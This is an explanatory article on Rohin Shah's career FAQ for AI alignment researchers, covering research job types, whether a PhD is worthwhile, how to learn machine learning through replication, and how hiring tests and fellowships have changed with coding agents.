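# Rohin Shah's "FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers"

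## What is Rohin Shah's FAQ, and which research jobs does it describe?

"FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers" is a page of career advice on the personal website of Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than today's. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, such as testing whether one model can catch another's mistakes. Others use mathematics or argument to study systems that nobody has built yet. Shah wrote the FAQ for people who want to do either kind of technical research and are deciding which job to aim for, whether to take a PhD, what to learn and which problems to work on.

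Shah began a PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. He joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe, aligned AI was important, according to CHAI's profile *Rohin Shah*. There he researched AI systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what that person wants. He finished his PhD in 2020 and went to DeepMind as a research scientist. In 2018 he had also started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly set of summaries and opinions on new papers. It had more than 2,400 subscribers by April 2021, according to the EA Forum's page *Alignment Newsletter*. The newsletter is now on hiatus.

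The FAQ exists partly to reduce the amount of email Shah receives, and his homepage asks people with career questions to read it before they write to him. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, published in June 2026, Shah said that researchers who email him about their plans will probably get little reply because he receives "way too many emails".

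### Dates and versions

A bibliography entry dates Shah's *FAQ* (2021) to 4 January 2021, but he kept revising it. The job descriptions below are based on the copy of his job list in Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide for newcomers published in June 2022. In that copy, the writer counts the researchers he could name "in April 2022", more than a year after the FAQ was first posted. Shah said in a June 2023 interview, which Wiblin and Harris published as *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), that he had tried to keep the page up to date, including its list of resources. He linked to it again in early 2024 from his notice of openings on his team at DeepMind, and the request on his homepage was still there in a copy cached in September 2026. Rogers-Smith's copy lacks any changes Shah made after the spring of 2022.

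Rogers-Smith describes his section on types of work as "almost all copied" from the FAQ, and he lists Shah among the people who gave him feedback on the guide, so Shah had a chance to object. A draft of the guide more cautiously labels the same section "adapted from Rohin Shah". The visible additions are small. Rogers-Smith appears to have added a few words in square brackets, namely the date "as of May 2022" after a remark about one employer and the name Anthropic next to OpenAI's in a remark about job titles. The draft also has a footnote on research taste in his own voice. He wrote the rest of the guide himself or took it from half a dozen other people, so it is poor evidence of what Shah thinks.

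The AI-generated abstract of the FAQ in the bibliography entry divides the jobs the same way Rogers-Smith does but uses different terms. It calls the person who carries out projects a "research helper", where Rogers-Smith has "research contributor", and it calls theoretical work "conceptual". Either Shah changed his terms between versions or Rogers-Smith changed them in copying.

### The six jobs

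Shah's list covers only direct technical research, so it leaves out AI governance, field-building and other supporting work. Four of the six jobs combine a type of research with a role. The research is either theoretical or empirical, where "empirical" means running experiments on machine-learning (ML) systems. The role is either research lead, valued mainly for choosing and directing good projects, or research contributor, valued mainly for carrying them out quickly and well.

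A theoretical research lead proposes and directs projects that can be solved with a lot of thinking and writing, and perhaps a little programming. These researchers work at universities, companies and nonprofits, or independently. Some of the work is mathematical and produces a theorem or a new formal framework. Conceptual work is closer to philosophy and uses mathematics as one way to tell whether a problem has been solved. Later in his guide, Rogers-Smith gives Evan Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization* as an example of conceptual work and Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction as an example of mathematical work.

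Theoretical research contributors are rare, probably because whoever works out the details of an argument is already doing most of the research, which makes the work hard to delegate. In the spring of 2022, their only known employer was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit directed by Paul Christiano, and Shah just advised anyone interested to read ARC's hiring post.

The empirical research lead proposes and runs projects to achieve or understand something new with current ML systems. Outside universities, the employers listed in the FAQ are DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a small safety nonprofit. Empirical research contributors work in teams at the same companies and nonprofits, on projects that other people proposed.

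A professor is a research lead who also takes on graduate students, mentors them in the professor's research agenda, and teaches classes. Universities seldom test candidates on programming or ML ability, although most people need both to get through the PhD that comes first.

Finally, software engineers build the software that experiments run on. They may write a framework for training a neural network too large for a single graphics processor, or clean up a codebase so that colleagues can try ideas faster. Shah advises people to aim for this job only if they already have the skills, can learn them quickly, or have some reason to expect that they could become world-class at it but not at any of the other jobs.

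| Job | PhD | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical research lead | Helpful, not required | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste; strong knowledge of alignment |
| Theoretical research contributor | No expectation given | None listed |
| Empirical research lead | Not strictly required, but most have one | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and ML; moderate programming and ML engineering |
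| Empirical research contributor | Not required | Strong programming; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment; strong ML engineering in most posts |
| Professor | Required | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication |
| Software engineer | No expectation given | Strong software engineering |

Research taste, which appears in four of the six rows, is the ability to judge which research questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Rogers-Smith's draft gives roughly this as his "best definition so far" and refers readers to the FAQ's question about what skills a PhD teaches. *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, a June 2022 forum post replying to his guide, describes it more actively, as working out which problem to tackle next, explaining why the choice makes sense, and repeating this until you can do it unaided. In a reply to that post, Shah suggested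 several ways a student might acquire taste other than from an adviser's example, including talking often with other students, and trying many projects quickly and learning from how they turn out. He was a bit sceptical that students absorb it by reading lots of papers.

Theoretical work demands the most taste because theorists rarely get real-world evidence that they are wrong. An experimenter with a bad idea will often get a disappointing result within months, but a theorist with a mistaken framework can go on proving things inside it for years, and the proofs won't show that the framework has no bearing on real AI systems.

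The list leaves out some roles even within technical alignment. A commenter on Rogers-Smith's guide argued that the field also needs social scientists, because work on truthful AI soon raises old questions about what counts as acceptable evidence. The commenter also saw a need for specialists in recruiting and managing the people who label data and judge models' answers. This seems right, and neither group fits well under "contributor", since the list describes contributors mainly by how well they program.

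### Leads and contributors

Shah distinguishes leads from contributors by how they are expected to add value. Leads do so mainly by picking good projects and steering them, while contributors do so mainly by finishing projects quickly. His stated reason for the distinction is that people with PhDs tend to fill the lead jobs, so someone deciding whether to get a PhD needs to know which role to aim for.

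To see how the work is divided, suppose a team in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, wants to know whether a language model carries some internal signal when it states a falsehood that it has the information to recognise. The lead first needs an argument that the question deserves half a year of several people's time, perhaps that developers could use such a signal to check a model's honesty on subjects where they can't judge each answer themselves. Next the lead defines success. The team will train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Because a probe can easily do well on the kind of statement it was trained on, the lead may require it to work on unfamiliar subjects and to beat the simpler method of asking the model whether its statement was true. The lead also decides what result would lead the team to give up.

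The contributor decides how to implement this, including which layers of the network to record, how to store the recordings, and how many statements are needed to trust a difference between two methods. Some of these choices can determine the conclusion. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Shah complained that academic researchers often spend too little time tuning the ordinary method they compare their own against, which makes the new method look better than it is. In the example, the contributor is responsible for tuning both methods.

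Then the contributor notices that the false statements in the dataset are longer than the true ones, so the probe may have learned to detect length. Nobody asked for that check, and deciding whether to rebuild the dataset or continue with a caveat takes research judgement, even though the question arose during an engineering task. The lead, in turn, must know enough about the code and data to tell a broken experiment from a wrong hypothesis. Shah described this kind of research to Wiblin and Harris in 2023: "You do the work and then the plan changes."

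This is why the list includes moderate research taste for contributors and moderate programming skill for leads. Job titles have never matched the distinction between leads and contributors exactly either. DeepMind, cited as an employer that makes the distinction explicit, had Research Scientists and Research Engineers. Both could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and colleagues that it was worth doing, but only the scientists were expected to. OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff".

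Shah's own team has since moved some way towards the second arrangement. In February 2025 Google DeepMind still invited applications for the two separate roles. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a single role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean more towards engineering and others more towards science. The formal advertisement from the same month, Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), still uses the old title "research engineer".

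The team's needs have shifted as well. In 2023 Shah said the bottleneck on new research ideas was people who could lead projects or build a team. In the later interview he said that his team had plenty of good ideas and a greater need for people who would implement the obvious one, and that software engineering mattered more than it had two years earlier. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, also report a greater focus on "landing things in production". So contributors' skills are now more valuable at an organisation that once gave contributors the less prestigious title.

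### How the vocabulary spread

Many newcomers encountered Shah's terms second-hand. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published a version of the guide by Rogers-Smith and Jones, with minor updates by Jones, and had it narrated as a podcast. A commenter on the original guide pointed out that 80,000 Hours had based its *AI safety technical research career review* (2023) on the guide.

Adam Gleave credits "Rohin Shah's terminology" for the phrase "research lead" in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a post he wrote with Ortega and McGowan that mainly reflects Gleave's opinions. But the phrase was in wider use. In November 2021, before Rogers-Smith's guide, the *AI safety researcher career review* gave "research lead" as the eventual aim of a career in the field, though it sorted the jobs into research and engineering.

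On Shah's list, a lead is someone whose job is to propose and direct projects. Gleave and colleagues start from nearly the same definition but emphasize people who can develop a whole research agenda of their own, which they estimate typically takes around five years to learn. Many people who competently run one project after another would be leads by Shah's definition but still in training by the stricter standard of Gleave and colleagues.

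## Does an alignment researcher need a PhD?

The question matters most to people who want to lead research, since professors must have a PhD and contributors to empirical work don't need one.

Shah's argument, as copied in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, starts by observing that lead jobs tend to go to people with PhDs. At DeepMind in 2022, this was partly because the company required a PhD for research scientists but not for research engineers. But Shah saw the same pattern at organisations without this rule. His explanation is that PhDs teach "research skills that are hard to learn by other routes".

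However, in April 2022 he could name ten people without PhDs who were effectively research leads and seemed clearly worth funding, so the degree isn't necessary. He also thought it plausible that several of them would do much better work in five years' time if they got a PhD instead of carrying on as they were. The number ten is hard to interpret because Shah gives no matching count of research leads with PhDs.

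### Training or selection

The same pattern could appear even if PhDs taught nothing, because the best programmes admit people who can already do research. Rogers-Smith estimated in 2022 that applicants needed roughly two publications for a decent chance at a top-20 machine-learning programme: a first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller event attached to a conference) and a paper as about third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Applicants to the top ten needed more. Papers published after applying don't count, so an undergraduate has perhaps three years to produce both, and Rogers-Smith warns that this takes luck. He suggests that those who fall short spend a year or more as a research assistant.

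Some of the people who meet that standard would have ended up leading research anyway. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, which thanks Gleave and Shah, says that readers who "could get into a top 10 machine learning PhD" would be on track to become a research lead. The wording doesn't make clear how much depends on doing the PhD and how much on being good enough to get in.

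Shah discussed this problem in the comments on *What's the causal effect of a PhD*. Gavin, who wrote the post, thought a PhD was about 70% likely to improve research taste if the advisor has good taste and time to spare, and 20% likely without that condition. Shah put both at about 95% for someone who goes to Berkeley straight from a bachelor's or master's degree. His estimates were for whether a PhD improves taste at all, and he added that they might depend heavily on the school being UC Berkeley. Gavin agreed about Berkeley and explained that he had been thinking of roughly the world's top 200 universities.

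Gavin then proposed a tougher test, asking whether a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work around a full-time job. For many applicants, the relevant comparison is with the same years in a full-time research job with a good manager, which is tougher still. Marius Hobbhahn, who was doing a PhD at the time, thought the job is usually better. He said his PhD taught him to understand one topic deeply and to keep working on a problem when he couldn't ask anyone for help, but thought people could learn most of this "with less suffering" elsewhere.

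Shah is very probably right that a PhD in a strong department improves research skill, but his observation about who holds lead jobs can't show how much of the difference comes from the training. A randomised trial could settle that. Gavin suggested asking people who were undecided about a graduate school offer to let chance decide, but he called his own idea "slow and daft", and nobody seems to have run the trial.

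### Gleave's case for doctoral training

Gleave and colleagues make a stronger case because they explain how the training works. Testing a research idea can easily take six months, so someone who learns only from finished projects gets feedback on about two ideas a year. An experienced advisor can often tell immediately whether an idea is promising, so a student who brings a new idea to each weekly meeting gets about 26 judgements in those six months. The student also hears the advisor's reasons and can practise predicting what the advisor will say, ideally doing the same with several other good researchers.

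An advisor's judgement is only a forecast, however, and a student can learn bad taste just as quickly from an advisor who forecasts badly. Gleave and colleagues accept that where people study matters enormously. They also say that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a project would matter for safety if it succeeded, unless other people in the department care about that question. This is a large concession, because an alignment researcher needs to know which results would help as well as which experiments will work. Gleave and colleagues recommend filling the gap with safety conferences and internships.

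By this reasoning, independent researchers do badly because most lack a mentor. Gleave and colleagues think that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that occasional comments on a document are no substitute. Lacking a mentor matters less in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, because experiments give quick results.

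Shah argues that companies often set research agendas from the top, so an engineer in a contributor job gets little practice in choosing what to work on. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and their junior staff may not make good mentors. He still recommends a contributor job for a year or two, since people learn engineering faster in a company than in a university. He also thinks that an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

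The claim about companies fits Shah's own team poorly. He wrote in Google DeepMind's February 2025 hiring post that team members generally choose their own projects, if they can convince him the work would help and can find enough collaborators. Work on the company's Frontier Safety Framework involved somewhat more assigned tasks. About ten team members also mentored people outside the company, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. So at least one large lab offers some of the practice and mentoring that Gleave and colleagues expect people to miss in industry.

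Contributors sometimes become leads, though the AI-generated abstract of Shah's FAQ describes such moves as relatively uncommon. Neel Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual contributor, according to Wiblin, and took over its mechanistic interpretability team when the previous lead stepped down.

### Objections to the PhD

The first commenter under the essay by Gleave and colleagues thought it had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad methods. The commenter said that students learn to write obscurely and to treat ideas as property, and that some face incentives to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless the advisor does clear and honest research. A respondent agreed that applicants should study an advisor's work and ask current students hard questions before accepting an offer, but argued that even an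 ordinary programme drills students in some basics, such as comparing a new method with an existing one, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. The respondent often found these missing from safety research by people with neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

Shah's complaint to 80,000 Hours about poorly tuned comparisons weakens that reply a little. He blames the pressure to publish a lot of novel work rather than cheating, so a student can learn to include a comparison without learning to make it fair. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes a related pressure on academics, who need papers in prestigious journals and topics that a funding committee likes in order to get grants.

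Another objection is that industry trains researchers just as well. One commenter on Gleave's essay guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better, though perhaps not at DeepMind. Someone with no undergraduate degree described publishing machine-learning papers without much mentoring, joining OpenAI, and then exploring their own research directions with a manager's help, but warned against generalising from such an unusual case. A sceptic replied that, from what friends had told them, Google and DeepMind didn't seem like natural places to train researchers from scratch.

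These are all anecdotes, and they compare jobs and PhDs in general, while an applicant has to choose between particular offers. Rogers-Smith's advice to apply for both, and probably take the job if it would bring better mentoring, seems sensible. He adds that people who are undecided should do research first. Research experience also helps with engineering applications, whereas engineering experience helps less with PhD applications, which depend mainly on publications and reference letters.

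A PhD can also be miserable. A commenter who hoped to avoid depression listed low pay, advisors with little incentive to teach, and the number of PhD students who tell other people not to do one. Gleave and colleagues call the mental health of graduate students "notoriously bad" and say support is often limited. But they suspect mental health may be as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits, since creating something new with little feedback is hard anywhere. In the comments, Gleave declined to predict who would enjoy a PhD and suggested trying academic research first, through a thesis or a short job as a research assistant. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that a good master's thesis is only partial evidence, because a PhD lasts longer and often has a different supervisor and topic. Rogers-Smith advises people prone to anxiety, depression or ADHD to take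 particular care to find a supportive advisor.

### Universities without the largest models

In 2023 Wiblin and Harris published Shah's answer to a listener who asked whether a PhD was less valuable now that private companies had much stronger models than universities. He said that in one way PhDs had become far more valuable. When he was a student, CHAI was basically the only place to do a PhD on safety, so most people had to do one on another subject or not do one at all. By 2023 it was much more feasible to do one on safety.

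Shah thinks that how much a student loses by not having the largest models depends on the topic. They help with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, because a more capable model gives better critiques. They matter less for interpretability. Red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, had received so little attention that even work on small models seemed worthwhile. He liked the last two topics about as much as the ones that favoured companies.

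His team has since divided its work along similar lines. In the February 2025 post, he said he used to want the team to work on whatever seemed most important, but now preferred projects that needed a laboratory's models, computing power or confidential knowledge, or that Google DeepMind would eventually use. He was more likely to recommend outside collaboration for other projects. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that they often have ideas for projects that gain little from being done inside a company and can be done better elsewhere. A PhD student could work on many of these projects.

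Demand for leads has changed more. In 2023, Shah thought the bottleneck was people who could lead projects, and he said DeepMind would be "extremely excited" to hire them. That was a good practical reason to spend years becoming one. His team now has a greater need for implementers, so spending five years mainly on research taste looks like a weaker bet for someone who wants a job there, though Shah still values taste.

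### Short timelines

A PhD also delays a career. A student who starts a five-year programme in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. Rogers-Smith thought that PhDs looked bad if AGI was five years away and that the delay mattered less if it was fifteen. Gleave and colleagues reasoned that a ten-year horizon still left five years for research after five years of training. A commenter objected that AGI expected "within ten years" might arrive next year, so people should start research immediately. Another replied that research needn't be useful in every possible future. A PhD that tripled the quality of someone's work could be worth doing even if it halved the time they had for that work.

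Suppose, purely for illustration, that training takes five years, produces nothing useful in that time, and then triples the quality of a person's research. Someone who skips the training produces one unit of research a year. Both can contribute only until some date after which human research is no longer useful.

If the window closes after exactly *T* years, starting now yields *T* units and training first yields 3(*T* − 5). Training first yields more when 3(*T* − 5) > *T*, or when *T* is more than 7.5 years.

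Now suppose that nobody knows the date and the window has the same chance of closing every year. The expected time remaining is always the same, say *M* years, however long the window has been open. Starting now yields *M* units on average, while training yields 3*qM*, where *q* is the chance that the window is still open after five years. Training therefore yields more when *q* is more than one third. If the window's half-life is *h* years, *q* equals 2 to the power of −5/*h*, and training yields more when *h* is more than 5 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 3.2 years, which corresponds to about a 20% chance of closing each year.

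So uncertainty about the date can favour training, contrary to the commenter's conclusion. With a half-life of ten years, as in the commenter's example, training yields about 2.1 times as much research on average. The window may close next year, but it also has a 25% chance of staying open for twenty years, which would give the trained researcher a large advantage. Someone who is confident that the window will close by 2033 can't count on those long futures and should use the fixed-date calculation. The average also leaves out a serious risk. With a half-life of 3.2 years, two in three students would graduate too late to contribute anything.

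Two of the assumptions are unrealistic. As another commenter pointed out, PhD students spend most of their time on research, so a student with a safety topic produces something useful during the PhD. People who skip the PhD also get better at research on the job. The table shows how the thresholds move if the student works at half the untrained rate during the PhD, if the quality of the person who skips it doubles after five years of work, or both.

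| Useful research during the PhD | Quality after five years without a PhD | Training wins if the window closes after | Training wins if the half-life exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 7.5 years | 3.2 years |
| Half the untrained rate | Unchanged | 6.25 years | 2.2 years |
| None | Doubled | 10 years | 5 years |
| Half the untrained rate | Doubled | 7.5 years | 3.2 years |

A PhD student who did safety research throughout the program as fast as they could have without training would lose nothing by training, if they would not have improved outside the PhD. This is why Shah's point about safety PhDs matters so much for people with short timelines. A PhD on an unrelated topic may delay their safety research by the full five years.

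The tripling matters even more, and it was only one commenter's supposition. If a PhD made research 1.5 times as good, with the other assumptions unchanged, the thresholds would rise to 15 years for a fixed date and about 8.5 years for the half-life. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* warns against planning around a single median date for AGI or deferring entirely to forecasting sites. A reader accepted both warnings but didn't think they established the claim in the title. The arithmetic supports that objection, since plausible half-lives fall on both sides of the threshold.

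It's also unclear what would close the window. According to Wiblin's summary of the later interview, Shah expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, to take years after the first automated researchers appear, because those will be expensive and inefficient. He also expects such systems to speed up alignment research. That might leave a newly trained human with little to add, or it might make someone who can judge research ideas more useful.

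### What employers ask for

Shah's 2022 statement that DeepMind required research scientists to have PhDs is out of date. In his February 2025 post, he told applicants for that job that it was fine not to have a PhD if they could "demonstrate comparable research skill". The formal advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, listed extensive research experience as a requirement, with a PhD in machine learning as an example, and also listed the degree as an advantage.

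Later Google DeepMind job ads for other safety teams follow the same pattern. In *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety*, from late 2025, the company asked for a PhD "or equivalent practical experience". In 2026 it used nearly the same words for a much more senior post, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, and also asked for six years of experience and at least one scientific publication.

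Google's July 2026 notice for research engineers on Shah's team requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and experience working with research teams. Years spent on a machine-learning PhD would presumably count towards the three. Farquhar and Shah don't mention a degree in their post from that month, and say that some roles depend more on engineering skill than on research experience.

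These are minimum requirements, and they don't show who gets the jobs. DeepMind could say it accepts equivalent experience and still hire mostly scientists with doctorates. There seems to be no public count of the degrees held by safety staff at any large laboratory. Commenters on Gleave's essay said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs, many with only a bachelor's degree, though usually with some earlier research or machine-learning experience.

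## How should a newcomer learn machine learning and engineering?

Shah says contributors to empirical work need to be strong programmers and usually strong ML engineers, able to get neural networks to train and run correctly. Leads can manage with moderate skill in both. Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* gives a detailed plan for reaching those levels.

### The learning sequence

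The plan starts with Python and the mathematics behind neural networks. Each layer of a network uses linear algebra to multiply lists of numbers by large tables of adjustable numbers. Calculus shows which way to adjust each number in the tables to reduce the network's error. Probability is needed because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the right one.

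Rogers-Smith thinks students can comfortably start deep learning after about a semester of university mathematics and keep studying mathematics alongside it. He recommends combining a conventional lecture course with a hands-on one, such as fast.ai or the tutorials for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. He then suggests picking one subfield, reading about ten of its main papers and replicating a few of the foundational ones.

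Supervised research comes next. Rogers-Smith would choose a supervisor who has time and supervises well rather than a famous one, and would work on whatever the supervisor finds interesting, even if it has nothing to do with alignment. Beginners who pursue their own ideas usually get less mentoring. He shares Shah's doubts about learning engineering at a university, where few students are excellent engineers and advisors seldom put much effort into teaching engineering. People aiming for contributor jobs may learn more from a software internship, or from an open-source project if one of its senior developers will mentor them.

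### Theory first or practice first

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, argues that people from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need. He considers deep learning a shallow field by their standards, and says that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start doing research in it and that coding skill matters much more. Neel Nanda advises beginners in mechanistic interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, then learn from throwaway projects lasting one to five days.

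Nanda supervises a group within MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He reported in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that five of his eight fellows in one cohort had arrived with minimal experience of the subject and were doing "fantastically". But he had picked those eight from a competitive pool, so their success may be weak evidence of how an average beginner would do.

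Rogers-Smith warns that weak mathematical foundations cause trouble sooner or later. A newcomer can still start early, since someone whose network won't train soon finds out which mathematics they are missing. Ngo thinks alignment theory, by contrast, takes exceptional mathematical ability and a deep understanding of ML theory. He still tells theoretically minded beginners to work with models regularly, and to assume that their conceptual research is useless until they have turned it into code or theorems themselves.

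### What replication teaches

Paper replication means rebuilding a published method and reproducing its results. Rogers-Smith compares it to implementing a new algorithm "with training wheels", because the student knows the method works and what good performance looks like. If the results are bad, the student's code is probably at fault. In original research, a bad result might equally mean the idea is wrong, and a beginner has little chance of telling which.

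As an exercise, a student could write GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch in PyTorch. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, represents each token as 768 numbers, and processes up to 1,024 tokens at once through 12 blocks with the same structure. The student can first check that the new model has the right number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

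| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position table | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Twelve blocks | 12 × (12 × 768² + 13 × 768) | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

A student who gets 163,037,184 parameters has probably given the output layer its own token table, whereas GPT-2 reuses the one from the input. Even a correct total won't match the original GPT-2 paper, which gave the figure as 117 million. OpenAI later admitted that it had miscounted.

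Before training, the model should assign nearly equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss, the average of −ln *p* where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token, should therefore be near ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The student can also change the last token of a passage and confirm that the predictions at earlier positions stay the same. If they change, the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict, and its training loss will be misleadingly low.

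Finally, the student loads OpenAI's released parameters into the new code and runs the same sentence through both versions. The outputs should agree apart from rounding. A small, persistent difference may come from GELU, a function inside each block, because GPT-2 uses an approximation to it and the student may have used the exact formula. This comparison doesn't test the training code, so the student should also train a smaller version and check whether the loss falls as expected.

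None of this gives practice in choosing a question, because OpenAI had already decided what to build. Ngo suggests following a replication with an attempt to improve the method. BlueDot Impact's *I'm an experienced SWE* suggests an easier version, in which the engineer changes one variable or tests whether a safety technique that works on one model also works on another. Either way, the student has to predict something the paper doesn't report.

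Rogers-Smith advises against starting with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and points to papers on how its standard methods fail to replicate. A student who can't rely on the published result can't use it to check their own work.

### Hiring tests, 2022 and now

In 2022 employers treated the same exercises as rough hiring tests. Rogers-Smith quotes DeepMind's test for research engineers, under which anyone who could "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours" and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview. A Redwood Research staff member said people who could implement a transformer in PyTorch should already be talking to Redwood. Andy Jones of Anthropic asked whether a candidate could add a feature to a major ML library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. He was describing people Anthropic would hire immediately,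 not everyone who could become a good engineer.

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, can now write a working transformer in minutes, and Shah's team has changed its interviews accordingly. In their July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah say they mostly care how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents. Candidates can use agents without limit in every engineering interview, and the team expects most of those who don't use them to fail. The team asks no LeetCode questions, the short programming puzzles common in technology interviews, and its first interview is deliberately hard to practise for. Researchers on the team still have to be fairly skilled engineers.

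Fellowships such as MATS often set coding interviews that applicants must pass without a language model, according to the undated guide *How to be an AI safety research engineer*. It recommends practising on LeetCode, even though its writer dislikes it. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who get further in the empirical track may also face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and a test of research taste. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to the preceding cohort, which involved a coding test called the "applied AI assessment" and a taste test. Each took about an hour and a half, and the applicant found neither easy to prepare for. In an earlier version of the taste test, described in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, applicants judged a hypothetical research direction and could be graded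 "Cheated" for misusing AI tools.

An unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) examined whether CodeSignal, a timed commercial coding test, picks the right people. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one roughly 70–78% of the time. But in each of three cohorts, fellows' scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of their work. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

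That doesn't show coding skill is unimportant. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and anyone admitted with a low score presumably had some other strength, which would hide a real link between coding and performance. Even the full application predicted ratings poorly, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of their variation in three successive cohorts. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone can't do the work, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

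### Do fellowships beat degrees?

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* calls a degree "the second-class option" for anyone who can get into a fellowship. The writer, who works for BlueDot, argues that degrees take a long time and make students study material that doesn't matter, while fellowships teach AI safety directly.

MATS has the best figures. Its first full cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. By summer 2026 it was making about 120 offers from a pool of about 2,200 applicants, or one for every 18. MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and its latest page gives 75% for those who graduated before 2026. BlueDot's course is much shorter, and the guide puts the chance of getting a job after it at around 30%, without saying how soon or what kind of job.

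As with PhDs, selection may account for much of this success, so the rates aren't conclusive. The alumni's own accounts are a little more informative. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The respondents volunteered and were probably the more successful alumni. Still, much of what they valued was help in getting hired, which an ordinary degree may not provide in such a small field.

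Taking the fellowship first seems right for someone who can already program and has an offer. It takes months instead of years, and MATS pays a stipend of $19,200 and provides free housing, so little is lost if it goes badly. But few people have that choice, and a school-leaver shouldn't turn down a degree in the hope of getting a fellowship. As a compromise, the guide suggests that students work through the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme in ML for alignment, during their degree and live on the student loan.

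### What coding agents change

Shah's team has a growing need for engineers, even though AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah explained that implementation is hard because "there's so much stuff you have to check". A change that makes Gemini, Google's main model, safer might slow its replies or make it worse at following instructions, and Wiblin quotes him as saying there are probably a hundred such constraints. Engineers have to find out which of them a change has broken. Shah added that they must also build good evaluations and avoid overfitting to them, which means tuning a system until it does well on the test but not on the actual problem.

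Turning a clear description into code has lost more value than any other part of a contributor's work. Deciding what to check, noticing suspicious results and safely making changes to a large system are still as valuable as before. For example, the GPT-2 checks work just as well on code an agent wrote, but someone who has never built a transformer is unlikely to think of testing whether the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

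The evidence for this is thin. It is mainly one team's hiring policy and the explanation its leader, Shah, gave in December 2025, when agents were weaker. Neither is enough to predict how many contributors the team will want once agents do more of the checking.

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said learners should write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor when the main benefit of a task is the experience. When they just need something done and won't build on the code, they can leave it to an agent. A newcomer could follow this advice by writing their first replication by hand and doing the second with agents, looking for the agents' mistakes. They would need the practice with agents for an interview with Shah's team, and the practice by hand for any fellowship that still tests people without AI.

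Agents have also made a public replication weaker proof of skill, since the owner of a tidy repository may not have been able to write the code themselves. An account of what went wrong and how the student found the cause is probably better evidence, though an AI can write a plausible account too. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a "deluge of AI-assisted applications" had made his team less likely to advertise openly. The team had tried a trap question to catch language models, but it also caught about 5% of the humans. Personal references may therefore matter more. In the MATS data, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other type of reference, which favours newcomers who have already worked with people in the field.

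## How should a newcomer choose research problems?

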